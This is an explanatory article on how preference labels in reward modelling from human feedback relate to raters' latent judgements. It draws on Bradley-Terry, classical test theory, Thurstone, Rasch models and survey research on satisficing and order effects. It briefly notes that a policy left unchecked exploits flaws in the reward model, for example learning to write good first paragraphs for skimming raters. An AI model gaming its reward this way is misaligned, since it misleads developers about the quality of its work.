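# Recorded labels and latent judgements in reward modelling from human feedback

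## What a preference label records and how a reward model uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. People compare responses written by a language model, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made the method famous. Language models now supply many of the comparisons, but Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

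Reward modelling from human feedback depends on a record of what somebody clicked. Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers can differ from what they think, and psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, have developed a theory of that difference. How much of their work applies to reward models depends on exactly what the click records.

### One comparison, from prompt to click

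*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating project at Nvidia with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. The published data contain over 40,000 comparisons. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and two different language models answered each one.

In a worked example from the raters' guidelines, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 says Spain won in Munich on 13 July, and Response 2 says England won in Berlin on 14 July. Spain won in Berlin on 14 July, so Response 1 contains two mistakes and Response 2 only one. The guidelines still rank Response 1 higher because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. More generally, they put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and length may decide only when everything else is equal.

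The rater reads the conversation and both responses. Raters are encouraged to search the web to check facts but must not ask a language model. The rater then picks one of seven options: either response is slightly better, better or much better, or neither is valid. They justify the choice in a sentence or two. There is no option for a tie, so a rater who finds the responses equally good has to mark the shorter one as slightly better.

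Three to five people do this independently for each pair. Wang and colleagues then average the three scores closest together, or discard the pair if even those are far apart. The averaged scores clustered around "better" when the contractor Scale AI supplied the raters, and near the middle of the scale when the translation company Translated did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors train their raters differently, but the prompts also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

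Most of this detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert, developers usually reduce every answer to a binary signal, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A to some prompt. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a version with a parameter β for the rater's consistency:

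P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × [r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A scores one point more than B. With β = 1, the rater prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A more consistent rater with β = 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and a less consistent one with β = 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time. At β = 0, the probability is 50% whatever the scores. Standard training sets β to 1 for every rater, which hides an ambiguity, because doubling β and halving all the score differences leaves every probability unchanged. Adding a constant to all the scores also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on score differences.

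Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For the pair with a one-point difference, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. A label for A pulls the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B pulls them back together with a strength of 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, these pulls cancel when the difference is one point, so the scores settle there. Given enough data, the loss therefore turns whatever split the raters record into a score difference. The result is the same whether the 27 raters who chose B disagreed, misread or slipped.

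The loss is still used. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies it to preference data that the paper describes as noisy and often based on language models' verdicts.

### From scores to behaviour

The language model that trains against the reward model goes by the name of the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the higher scores. Unchecked, this leads the policy to exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

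maximise: average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

Here τ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Many papers, including that of Ouyang and colleagues, write this weight as β, which is unrelated to the consistency of raters. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

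Small errors in labels matter because of that exponential. If the starting model produces two responses equally often and raters split 55 to 45 between them, the score difference is about 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy then produces the favoured response e² times as often as the other, or roughly 88% of the time against 12%. If the raters split this way because they tended to read only the first paragraph, the policy has learned to write good first paragraphs.

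The popular method of direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues point out, it still uses the same hidden score and Bradley-Terry link, so it has the same problem.

### What "preference" can mean

People in the field use "preference" for at least three things: the *recorded label*, which is the choice or score the rater entered; the rater's *latent judgement*, which is the unobserved assessment the label is supposed to express; and the *quality* the instructions asked the rater to judge.

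Which response counts as better depends on the instructions given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions carefully could have preferred one response in training and the other in evaluation. The raters also had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the users wanted. A label records only a comparison, and Lambert notes that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

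There are two kinds of latent judgement. The *formed judgement* is the assessment the rater reached before answering, if there was one. The *considered judgement* is the assessment the same rater would reach after reading carefully under the same instructions. This is a counterfactual, and in most rating projects nobody observes it.

The football question shows how a recorded label can differ from the rater's latent judgement. In each row of the table, the rater has marked Response 2, which names England, as better.

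| What happened | Recorded label | Formed judgement | Considered judgement | Better under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater meant to click the other button | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The rater skimmed, and compared only the dates and places | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The rater read everything, but believes that England won | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A misclick, a skimmed response and a mistaken belief about the facts can all produce the same label, and the reward model trains on each in the same way. The remedies differ, however. Misclicks are mostly *random error*, which averages out over repeated answers, so a few more raters will usually outvote one. Skimming is worse because it causes *systematic error*. Hurried readers tend to go wrong in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't correct the label. Lambert lists "prefix bias", where the beginning of a response has an outsized influence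 on the choice, among the known faults of preference data. (Survey researchers class such shortcuts as satisficing, which means giving an answer that is merely good enough.) More careful reading doesn't help a rater who is wrong about the facts. Guidelines that encourage a web search help somewhat, since a careful rater would then look up the result, but a quick search can't settle many claims about code or medicine.

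A label can differ from the judgement the rater formed even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, Nvidia's guidelines require a rater who finds two responses equal to mark the shorter one as slightly better. The label then records a preference for brevity that the rater may not hold.

Recovering the rater's considered judgement is easy to confuse with recovering the quality itself. Recovering the judgement would correct the first two rows of the table but leave the third as it is. Recovering the quality would require knowledge that the rater lacked, so it is closer to fact-checking than to measurement. *Latent judgement* here always means the rater's own judgement.

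### The standard method already has a theory of the rater

Ordinary reward modelling already makes assumptions about the judgement behind a label. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each response has a hidden score, with random error around it, and Lambert describes the observed choices as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths. A rule that links a latent judgement to the recorded label is called a *response model*. Every reward model that learns from comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula has one.

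The formula allows for substantial error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated raters who followed the formula exactly, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless counterparts. The relation between data and performance that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. So a reward model can tolerate a great deal of error, provided the error has the form that the formula assumes.

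For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They treated the reward as a latent factor behind the choices, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They added this because people make slips at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right answer, whereas in the unmodified model the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference in reward grows.

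Suppose one response leads by six points and a misclick records the other as preferred. Under the plain formula, that label pulls the scores together at almost full strength. With the 10% allowance, the same label pulls less than a twentieth as strongly, because under the response model, a misclick is now a likelier explanation for the label than a mistaken score.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four other built-in assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and comparisons are independent, with no effect from who did the rating. Real choices violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to raters who want different things. A common partial fix is to give each rater a separate β. This gives careful raters more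 weight than erratic ones, but as long as β is positive, it only changes how random each rater's choices are around the same ranking, so it cannot represent a group of raters who reliably lean towards the wrong response.

A lean needs a term of its own. One could write

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × [r(A) − r(B)] + b)

where b is the extra pull of, say, a stronger opening paragraph on people who skim. Suppose again that 73% choose A, and let β = 1. With b fixed at zero, as in standard training, A earns a lead of one point. If b is 1, the lead shrinks to nothing, and the policy gains no reward for preferring A. Both versions fit the labels equally well. Somebody has to decide how much of the 73% reflects an assessment of the responses and how much the manner of answering, and leaving b out is also a decision.

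How much that decision matters will depend on the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say the usual pipeline assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the raters' answers recovers the signal. They accept this as a reasonable approximation where the criteria are clear, the raters' views are stable and the interface does not distort the answers, which may well be the case when one response is plainly better. They doubt it for contested or value-laden questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and treats the judgements in RLHF as survey measurements, which reflect both the person and the interface that collected them.

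On that view, choosing between "fitting the labels" and "fitting the judgement" means choosing between response models. One option is to keep the standard model and let every consistent pattern in the labels count towards the score. The other is to attribute some of those patterns to the way people answer, and remove them before the policy trains on the rest. Anyone who does this must say whether they are aiming for the formed or the considered judgement, and must have evidence, from the labels or elsewhere, of how large the correction should be. When is that evidence good enough to justify departing from the standard model?

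## What psychometrics means by the score behind a response

Psychometricians have to decide how far to trust a consistent pattern in people's answers whenever they score a test. Their oldest tool for this is classical test theory, which splits each answer into a stable part and an error. The theory carries over to reward modelling if we treat the responses in a preference dataset as the pupils being measured and the raters as the test questions.

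### The true score

The theory rests on one equation:

X = T + E

In the equation X = T + E, X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. Brennan (2021) calls this equation deceptively simple, because nobody can observe T or E. Most treatments therefore start by defining T as the average score a person would get over many repetitions of the same measurement.

Real repetitions won't do, since people remember their earlier answers. Lord and Novick (1968), in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld to get round this. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain so that he forgets the question, and asks again, many times over. Mr Brown isn't certain how he feels, so his answers vary. If he says yes 70% of the time, his true score is 0.7. (The political scientists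 Philip Converse and Christopher Achen disagreed over whether unstable answers show that people lack opinions or only that survey questions measure them badly.)

The name "true score" is misleading, because the score can differ from the rater's actual judgement. Suppose a rater is sure that response A is better but hits the wrong button one time in ten. If a label for A counts as 1 and a label for B as 0, the rater's judgement is 1 but the true score is 0.9. The gap can be much wider. Under Nvidia's rule for ties, when a rater has no preference, the true score indicates a firm preference for the shorter response.

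The errors average out to zero only because of how Lord and Novick define T. Astronomers who average repeated sightings of a planet also assume that their errors cancel, but a misaligned telescope would make that assumption false. In test theory the errors cancel by definition, because anything that pushes the answers the same way on every repetition counts as part of T. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* warns that if a test question puts some group at a disadvantage every time, the bias can be part of the true score, and better reliability won't remove it. Averaging many labels therefore recovers the *expected label*, which matches the judgement only if the labels have no shared bias.

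What counts as error also depends on what changes between repetitions. If the interface always shows response A on the left, a habit of favouring the left is part of T, but if it shuffles the sides, the habit becomes random error and averages out. One rater's liking for bullet points is part of that rater's true score, but in a large pool of raters with different tastes it is mostly error. So developers can turn some systematic error into random error through task design, but only when it comes from something they can shuffle. They can't do this with length, because changing a response's length means rewriting it.

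### What more raters can fix

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Reliability depends on the material as well as the raters. The same raters will look more reliable on pairs with large differences in quality than on close ones, because the true score, T, varies more.

According to *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh), a test is *valid* for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. Raters who always chose the longer response would agree perfectly, so their labels would have a reliability of 1 but no validity as a measure of helpfulness.

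Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out in 1910 how reliability grows with the number of measurements. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5 and five raters, this gives 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent.

Suppose raters score many pairs of responses on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and the variation in one rater's scores comes from three unrelated sources. The rater's judgement of the responses accounts for 30%, a bias towards longer responses that all the raters share accounts for 20%, and random error accounts for 50%. The judgement and the shared bias towards longer responses are both stable, so both count towards reliability.

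| Raters averaged | Reliability | Share from judgement | Share from length | Share from random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Averaging the ratings of five raters instead of using one raises the correlation between the scores and the judgement from 0.55 to 0.71. Adding more raters can never raise it past 0.77, and as it approaches that limit, the share of the variation that comes from length doubles. Reliability keeps rising towards 1, so a developer who tracked only reliability would think the scores were approaching a perfect measurement.

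### Is there anything behind the score?

The table treats the judgement as something separate from the scores, and classical test theory has no term for such a thing. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) objects that the true score is an operationalist concept. Operationalism holds that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it, so intelligence is whatever a given intelligence test measures, and a second test measures something else. A realist holds that the attribute exists whether or not anyone tests it, and that a test can measure it inaccurately.

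*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that psychologists who fit latent variable models are committed to realism about those variables, whatever they profess. They estimate a person's intelligence and also give the chance that the estimate is wrong, which makes sense only if there is a true value to estimate. They also give different people different questions and claim to measure the same ability in all of them. An operationalist would have to treat each set of questions as defining a separate ability. Reward modelling involves a similar claim, since different raters see different pairs of responses and developers pool the results into one score.

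The operationalist can fairly reply that a model may fit the data even when no latent attribute produced them. Borsboom and colleagues accept this, and cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the results, treated as answers to test questions, fitted a standard measurement model perfectly. So predicting new labels well does not by itself show that a reward model measures a judgement. A developer who only wants to forecast what raters will click, under the same guidelines and in the same interface, needs only the expected label.

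But that developer can no longer call any consistent pattern in the labels a mistake. If a new screen layout changed people's choices, an operationalist would have to say that the project now measured a different thing. Most developers would say that one of the layouts had distorted the answers, which requires a realist view of the judgement. That view is easier to defend for a rater's considered judgement than for Mr Brown's true score, because a developer can pay the same rater to spend an hour on a pair and see whether the answer changes, whereas nobody can wash a rater's brain to observe a true score.

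Realism about a rater's judgement doesn't require realism about "overall quality". Borsboom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. In a *reflective* model, the attribute produces the answers, as when a dominant person agrees with "I try to control others". In a *formative* model, the attribute is a summary of its indicators. Socioeconomic status is the usual example, because a pay rise increases a person's status but an increase in status doesn't cause the pay rise. Overall quality looks partly formative, because under Nvidia's guidelines it combines several qualities. Different guidelines would give a different summary, and neither would be wrong.

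### From handwriting to reward models

The Bradley-Terry model descends from an attempt to measure things that have no physical scale. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered a person comparing samples of handwriting. Each sample sets off a reaction in the judge, which Thurstone called a "discriminal process" to leave open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The reaction to a given sample varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever sample sets off the stronger reaction on that occasion.

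Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, sets out the resulting law. If S is the average reaction to a sample and σ its spread, then

S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reactions, and x is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the proportion of choices for A. If A is chosen 73% of the time, x is 0.61.

There are too many unknowns here to solve for, so Thurstone added assumptions in five "cases". Case 1 holds the correlation constant across pairs. Case 2 replaces one judge's repeated choices with single choices from many judges. Case 3 sets the correlation to zero, Case 4 assumes the spreads are similar, and Case 5 assumes they are equal. Under Case 5, the gap between two samples is x in some arbitrary unit. Thurstone thought Case 5 suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and, as Bramley observes, seems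 to have used it more than any other.

Reward models inherit these assumptions. The assumption of equal spreads is doubtful for chatbot responses, and Thurstone expected the spread to vary for complicated objects such as English compositions and oriental rugs. Case 2 matters more, because a model can fit a population without fitting any one member of it, as Borsboom and colleagues stress. When 73% of labels favour A, every rater might have a 73% chance of choosing A, or 73% of raters might always choose A and the rest always B. One label per rater can't distinguish these situations, but repeated labels from the same people could.

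Bradley-Terry makes one small change to Case 5, replacing the normal curve with the logistic curve, which is easier to compute. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, notes that the two curves differ by less than one percentage point after rescaling. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the same formula to rank chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

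*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to arrive at the formula. Some involve a theory of perception like Thurstone's, but others involve no psychology. For example, the formula gives the chance that one of two teams scores first if each scores at random at its own steady rate. A developer can therefore use Bradley-Terry without assuming that a latent judgement exists, and needs a separate argument to treat the score as one.

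Bramley quotes Thurstone calling the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone adds that its unit is frankly subjective but that the method still allows formal checks of consistency. If response A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, then A should score two points above C, and under Bradley-Terry 88% of raters should choose A over C. If only 60% do, a single scale can't describe the choices. Choices driven by a shared liking for longer responses can also pass this check, because differences in length add up in the same way.

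### Which rater effects cancel

Some raters are harder to please than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model for exams by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives this tendency its own term. It applies when raters score one object at a time on several questions with ordered answers, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". In the notation of Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, it reads

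log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives answer k instead of the answer just below it. The terms on the right are:

- θ, how much of the attribute the object has
- δ, how hard it is to agree with the question
- α, how severe the rater is
- τ_k, the extra threshold for answer k

Suppose a response has θ = 1, a question has δ = 0.2, and the threshold between "neutral" and "agree" is 0.3. For a rater of average severity (α = 0), the log-odds of "agree" over "neutral" are 0.5, so when the rater gives one of these two answers, it is "agree" 62% of the time. For a severe rater (α = 1), it is "agree" 38% of the time. The response is the same in both cases, but a reward model trained on raw scores would treat the difference as information about the response.

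Estimating severity requires some overlap in what raters score. The article *Rating, Judges and Fairness* suggests rotating the pairings of judges or giving all of them some common tasks; otherwise the work has to be assigned at random, on the assumption that each judge received equally good material. The estimates are also noisy when there are few scores per rater, so statisticians usually shrink them towards the average.

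Pairwise comparison avoids the problem. Andrich showed this by adding a term for the judge to Thurstone's account, and Bramley gives the algebra. Let F be the severity of the judge and e the random error:

reaction to A = S_A − F + e_A

reaction to B = S_B − F + e_B

difference = S_A − S_B + (e_A − e_B)

The rater's severity, F, cancels out when the rater compares two responses. A harsh rater thinks less of both but still prefers the same one. British exam boards adopted paired comparisons partly for this reason, because examiners no longer had to share a standard for what deserves a given grade.

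A taste for a particular feature does not cancel. Suppose the judge likes length, with strength w, and the responses have lengths L_A and L_B. Then

difference = S_A − S_B + w × (L_A − L_B) + (e_A − e_B)

A rater's taste for length drops out only if the responses are equally long. Andrich treats such preferences as a separate effect and considers them less likely with test questions than with things people have a taste for, such as food. Chatbot responses are surely more like food in this respect. If some raters like long responses and others like short ones, the values of w may roughly average out and mostly add noise. If most raters lean the same way, the average w remains as the extra term b in the modified Bradley-Terry formula.

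The cancelling also applies only to the direction of the choice. On a scale that runs to "much better", some raters will use the strong options more readily than others, and these differences stay in the data. This may partly explain why Scale AI's raters clustered around "better" in Nvidia's project. Ties cause a similar problem because raters vary in how readily they call two things equal. Bramley reports that the exam boards allowed no ties and sometimes told examiners who couldn't separate two scripts to toss a coin. A coin toss adds only random error, whereas Nvidia's rule adds a systematic bias.

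### Human and AI raters on one scale

When language models do the labelling, it matters whether they use a rating scale as people do. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this on comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions. Some analyses used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, and others used 5,990 comments.

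In the main comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human raters, then estimated each model's severity on that scale. All nine models were less severe than the median person, which here means they flagged content as hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

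A single severity figure for each model did not show how its severity varied with the question and the question order. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than their overall severity would predict, but were generally stricter about saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The examples suggest that they read these extreme questions more literally than people did. Reversing the question order made the four least capable models significantly more severe. For one of them, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

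The models' severity also varied with the group a comment attacked. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, it departed significantly from the model's usual level. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A model's overall severity would cancel out in pairwise labels, but this kind of effect would remain. If one response insulted Muslims and another insulted gay people equally badly, most of these models would tend to mark the first as worse.

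The study also found that the models could agree with one another even when their scale was faulty. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", but when Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no sensible order. The models still agreed well on most questions, with a score of 0.76 on violence, where 1 is perfect agreement, so checking agreement alone would have missed the fault. The fault may not matter much for a rough ordering, because the models' scale ranked the comments much as the human one did, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

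These results come from one subject and mostly from English text, and the models scored single comments instead of comparing pairs. A more basic limit is that the human ratings define the zero point, so a bias that nearly all the raters share is built into the comment scores and makes any model that lacks it look faulty. The results therefore can't show whether the models are too quick to flag comments about Muslims or the raters were too slow.

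### When raters read "helpful" differently

Everything so far assumes that the raters are answering the same question. Psychometricians call this *measurement invariance*, meaning that the instrument works the same way whoever uses it. Researchers in the Rasch tradition insist on it, so when answers don't fit the model, they take that as a sign of trouble with the questions or the raters, whereas most statisticians would look for a more flexible model. Bramley applies the same requirement to paired comparisons, where judges can differ in severity but must share an idea of what makes one script better than another.

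Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. For a user who has just lost a job, response A might explain how to claim benefits and give the deadlines, while response B is kind and reassuring. A rater who reads "helpful" as informative chooses A, and one who reads it as supportive chooses B. If raters split evenly between these readings, the reward model learns to score the responses equally, although every rater saw a clear difference.

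Repeating the question doesn't expose this, because each rater will give the same answer again. Both raters are reliable, and their labels express real judgements of different things. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the remedy depends on why the raters disagree. If they want different things from a chatbot, developers might train it to suit different users. If they merely read the instructions differently, developers should rewrite the instructions.

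The usual test is *differential item functioning* analysis. Exam boards use it to find unfair questions by comparing pupils of the same overall ability from two groups and checking whether one group does worse on a particular question. A rating project could similarly ask about accuracy, warmth and practical use separately, then check whether raters who agree on all three still differ on "helpful". If they do, they are probably weighing the three differently when they use the word. Many preference datasets don't allow this check because they record one overall choice per pair and little about who made it.

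Even a good dataset would reveal only differences between raters. If the developers meant "helpful" to include warmth and every rater took it to mean only "informative", no group would stand out and the labels would look excellent. To discover the mismatch, the developers would have to ask the raters what they thought the word meant.

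## Satisficing, or answering with too little thought

Raters who agree on what "helpful" means may still not make the effort to find out which response is more helpful. Survey researchers call this satisficing, a term they took from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people usually settle for an acceptable solution. Survey respondents have reason to do the same, because a careful answer takes work and rarely earns them anything extra.

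### Four steps from question to click

A standard account in survey research divides answering a question into four steps: *comprehension* of the question and options, *retrieval* of relevant information from memory, *integration* of that information into an answer, and *mapping* of the answer onto one of the options. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) use this account to predict where people who label data for AI will make mistakes.

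Suppose a user pastes in some code and asks why it returns one result too few. Response A is short and finds the mistake. Response B is three times as long and tidies up the code, but leaves the mistake in. Comprehension means understanding the guidelines, the user's request and both responses. Retrieval relies less on memory than in a survey, since most of the relevant information is on the screen, but the rater still has to find it and may need to run the code. Integration means weighing A's correct diagnosis against B's neater code. The rater has a formed judgement only after these steps, and then maps it onto an option such as "A is better".

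A conscientious rater can fail at any of these steps. Someone who can't program may not notice the mistake, and Nvidia's rule for ties distorts the mapping. Comprehension often fails because people skip the instructions. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which survey respondents tended not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they thought they already understood the concept. They note that OpenAI's rating interface for InstructGPT put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups.

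### Weak and strong satisficing

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the theory of survey satisficing in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). The paper describes two kinds of shortcut. In *weak satisficing*, people retrieve or integrate information in an incomplete or biased way. In *strong satisficing*, they skip retrieval and integration and pick an answer on some other basis.

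A weak satisficer might read only the first paragraph of each response about the code and choose B for its confident opening. That rater has formed a judgement, though a poor one. A strong satisficer might click B because it looks longer, click whichever response is on the left, or click at random.

Weak satisficing can favour an option because of where it appears. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, explain that people tend to look for reasons to accept the option they are considering, and stop once they find an acceptable one. On a printed list, this favours the options at the top (a *primacy effect*). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before, so the last has the advantage (a *recency effect*). Raters read responses on a screen, so the theory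 predicts that satisficing raters will favour the first.

Satisficing is thought to be more likely when a task is difficult, or when the person doing it has low ability or low motivation. All three conditions could plausibly arise in a rating project, where the responses may be long, the subject may be unfamiliar to the rater, and the pair may be the rater's hundredth of the day.

### Order effects in surveys

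The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of representative samples of American adults, provided an early test. In 1984 its interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) compared the answers of 905 people who saw the standard list, which began with good manners, with those of 446 who saw it in reverse. The table gives the share of each group who put each quality in their top three.

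| Quality | When near the top of the list | When near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Considerate of others | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Good manners | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Good student | 16.4% | 6.5% |

These shifts changed the ranking. On the standard list, good manners led being considerate by 26.4% to 24.9%. On the reversed list, being considerate led by 39.5% to 10.1%.

The effects were generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as the theory predicts. The assignment to lists was not perfectly random, since the people who saw the standard list were better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the effects look smaller than they were.

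They also found that people's choices reflected an underlying dimension, from valuing conformity to valuing self-direction, and that reversing the list did not change how each quality related to it. Survey researchers who wanted to study that dimension could therefore have used either list. This offers little reassurance for reward modelling, because its scores come from the shares themselves.

Raters usually choose between two options. Holbrook and colleagues gathered 548 experiments with two-option questions from Gallup telephone polls between 1995 and 2000. Interviewers read the options in one order to about half the respondents and in the opposite order to the rest. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last. The gain was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school but only 0.57 among those with at least some college education. It was larger for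 questions that were harder to understand, especially among less educated people. It also grew by about 0.03 points with each earlier question in the interview, though not in experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions.

### Straightlining, acquiescence and speeding

People who *straightline* give the same answer to every question in a set. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a third of the 1,468 respondents rated 13 qualities one at a time on a five-point scale of importance. According to Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and a further 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. In a rating project, someone who marks every pair "A is slightly better" would be straightlining.

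Some of these people may have been sincere, since all 13 qualities are desirable. Krosnick and Alwin argue that many were not, because removing those who made few distinctions brought the results closer to those of studies that had forced people to rank the qualities. The correlation between valuing conformity and valuing self-direction fell from −0.12 to as low as −0.47. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who rate both highly and equally make few distinctions, and removing them would tend to make the correlation more negative whether they answered from laziness or conviction.

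*Acquiescence* is the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. Pairwise comparison mostly avoids it because neither option is a yes, but it can affect yes-or-no questions such as "Is this response harmful?" *Speeding* is answering too fast to have read the question properly. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents slowed down after seeing a message that they were going too fast, and did not abandon the survey.

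### Findings that fit the theory poorly

The evidence for motivation is weaker than the evidence for difficulty and ability. Krosnick and Alwin found that parents made no more distinctions between the 13 qualities than other people did, though parents presumably care more about what children should be like. Bassili and Krosnick (2000) also note that several studies had contradicted many scholars' assumption that changes in wording or order would have more effect on people with weak attitudes.

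People with less cognitive ability should satisfice more, and working memory declines sharply in old age, so the order effect should be larger among older people. Holbrook and colleagues found nearly the same effect above and below the age of 65. An earlier analysis of polls from the 1970s had found a difference, but Holbrook and colleagues suspect it came from education, because older Americans were much less educated than younger ones at the time.

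The theory may also explain too much, since it allows for both primacy and recency. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, complained that researchers had not specified well when to expect each effect, and that many findings seemed inconsistent. The Gallup experiments partly resolve this, because significant recency effects outnumbered significant primacy effects by more than ten to one, as the theory predicts for questions read aloud. But 79% of the experiments showed no significant effect in either direction. Order matters much less when people choose between two short options than when they choose from a list of 13.

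### Shortcuts in labelling

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling task matters in the same way. They recruited 917 American crowdworkers to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts. Workers who saw both labels on a single screen marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. Those who were asked about hate speech on one screen and offensive language on a second marked 58.8% as offensive and 29.6% as hate speech.

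Survey researchers would have expected this. Respondents given a list of boxes often tick one or two plausible ones and barely look at the rest, whereas separate questions make them consider each option. The higher rate is not necessarily more accurate, though, because separate yes-or-no questions can also lead to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. The tweets had no agreed correct labels that could show which layout was better.

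In two other layouts, workers labelled all their tweets for one category and then went through them again for the other. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that category came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass.

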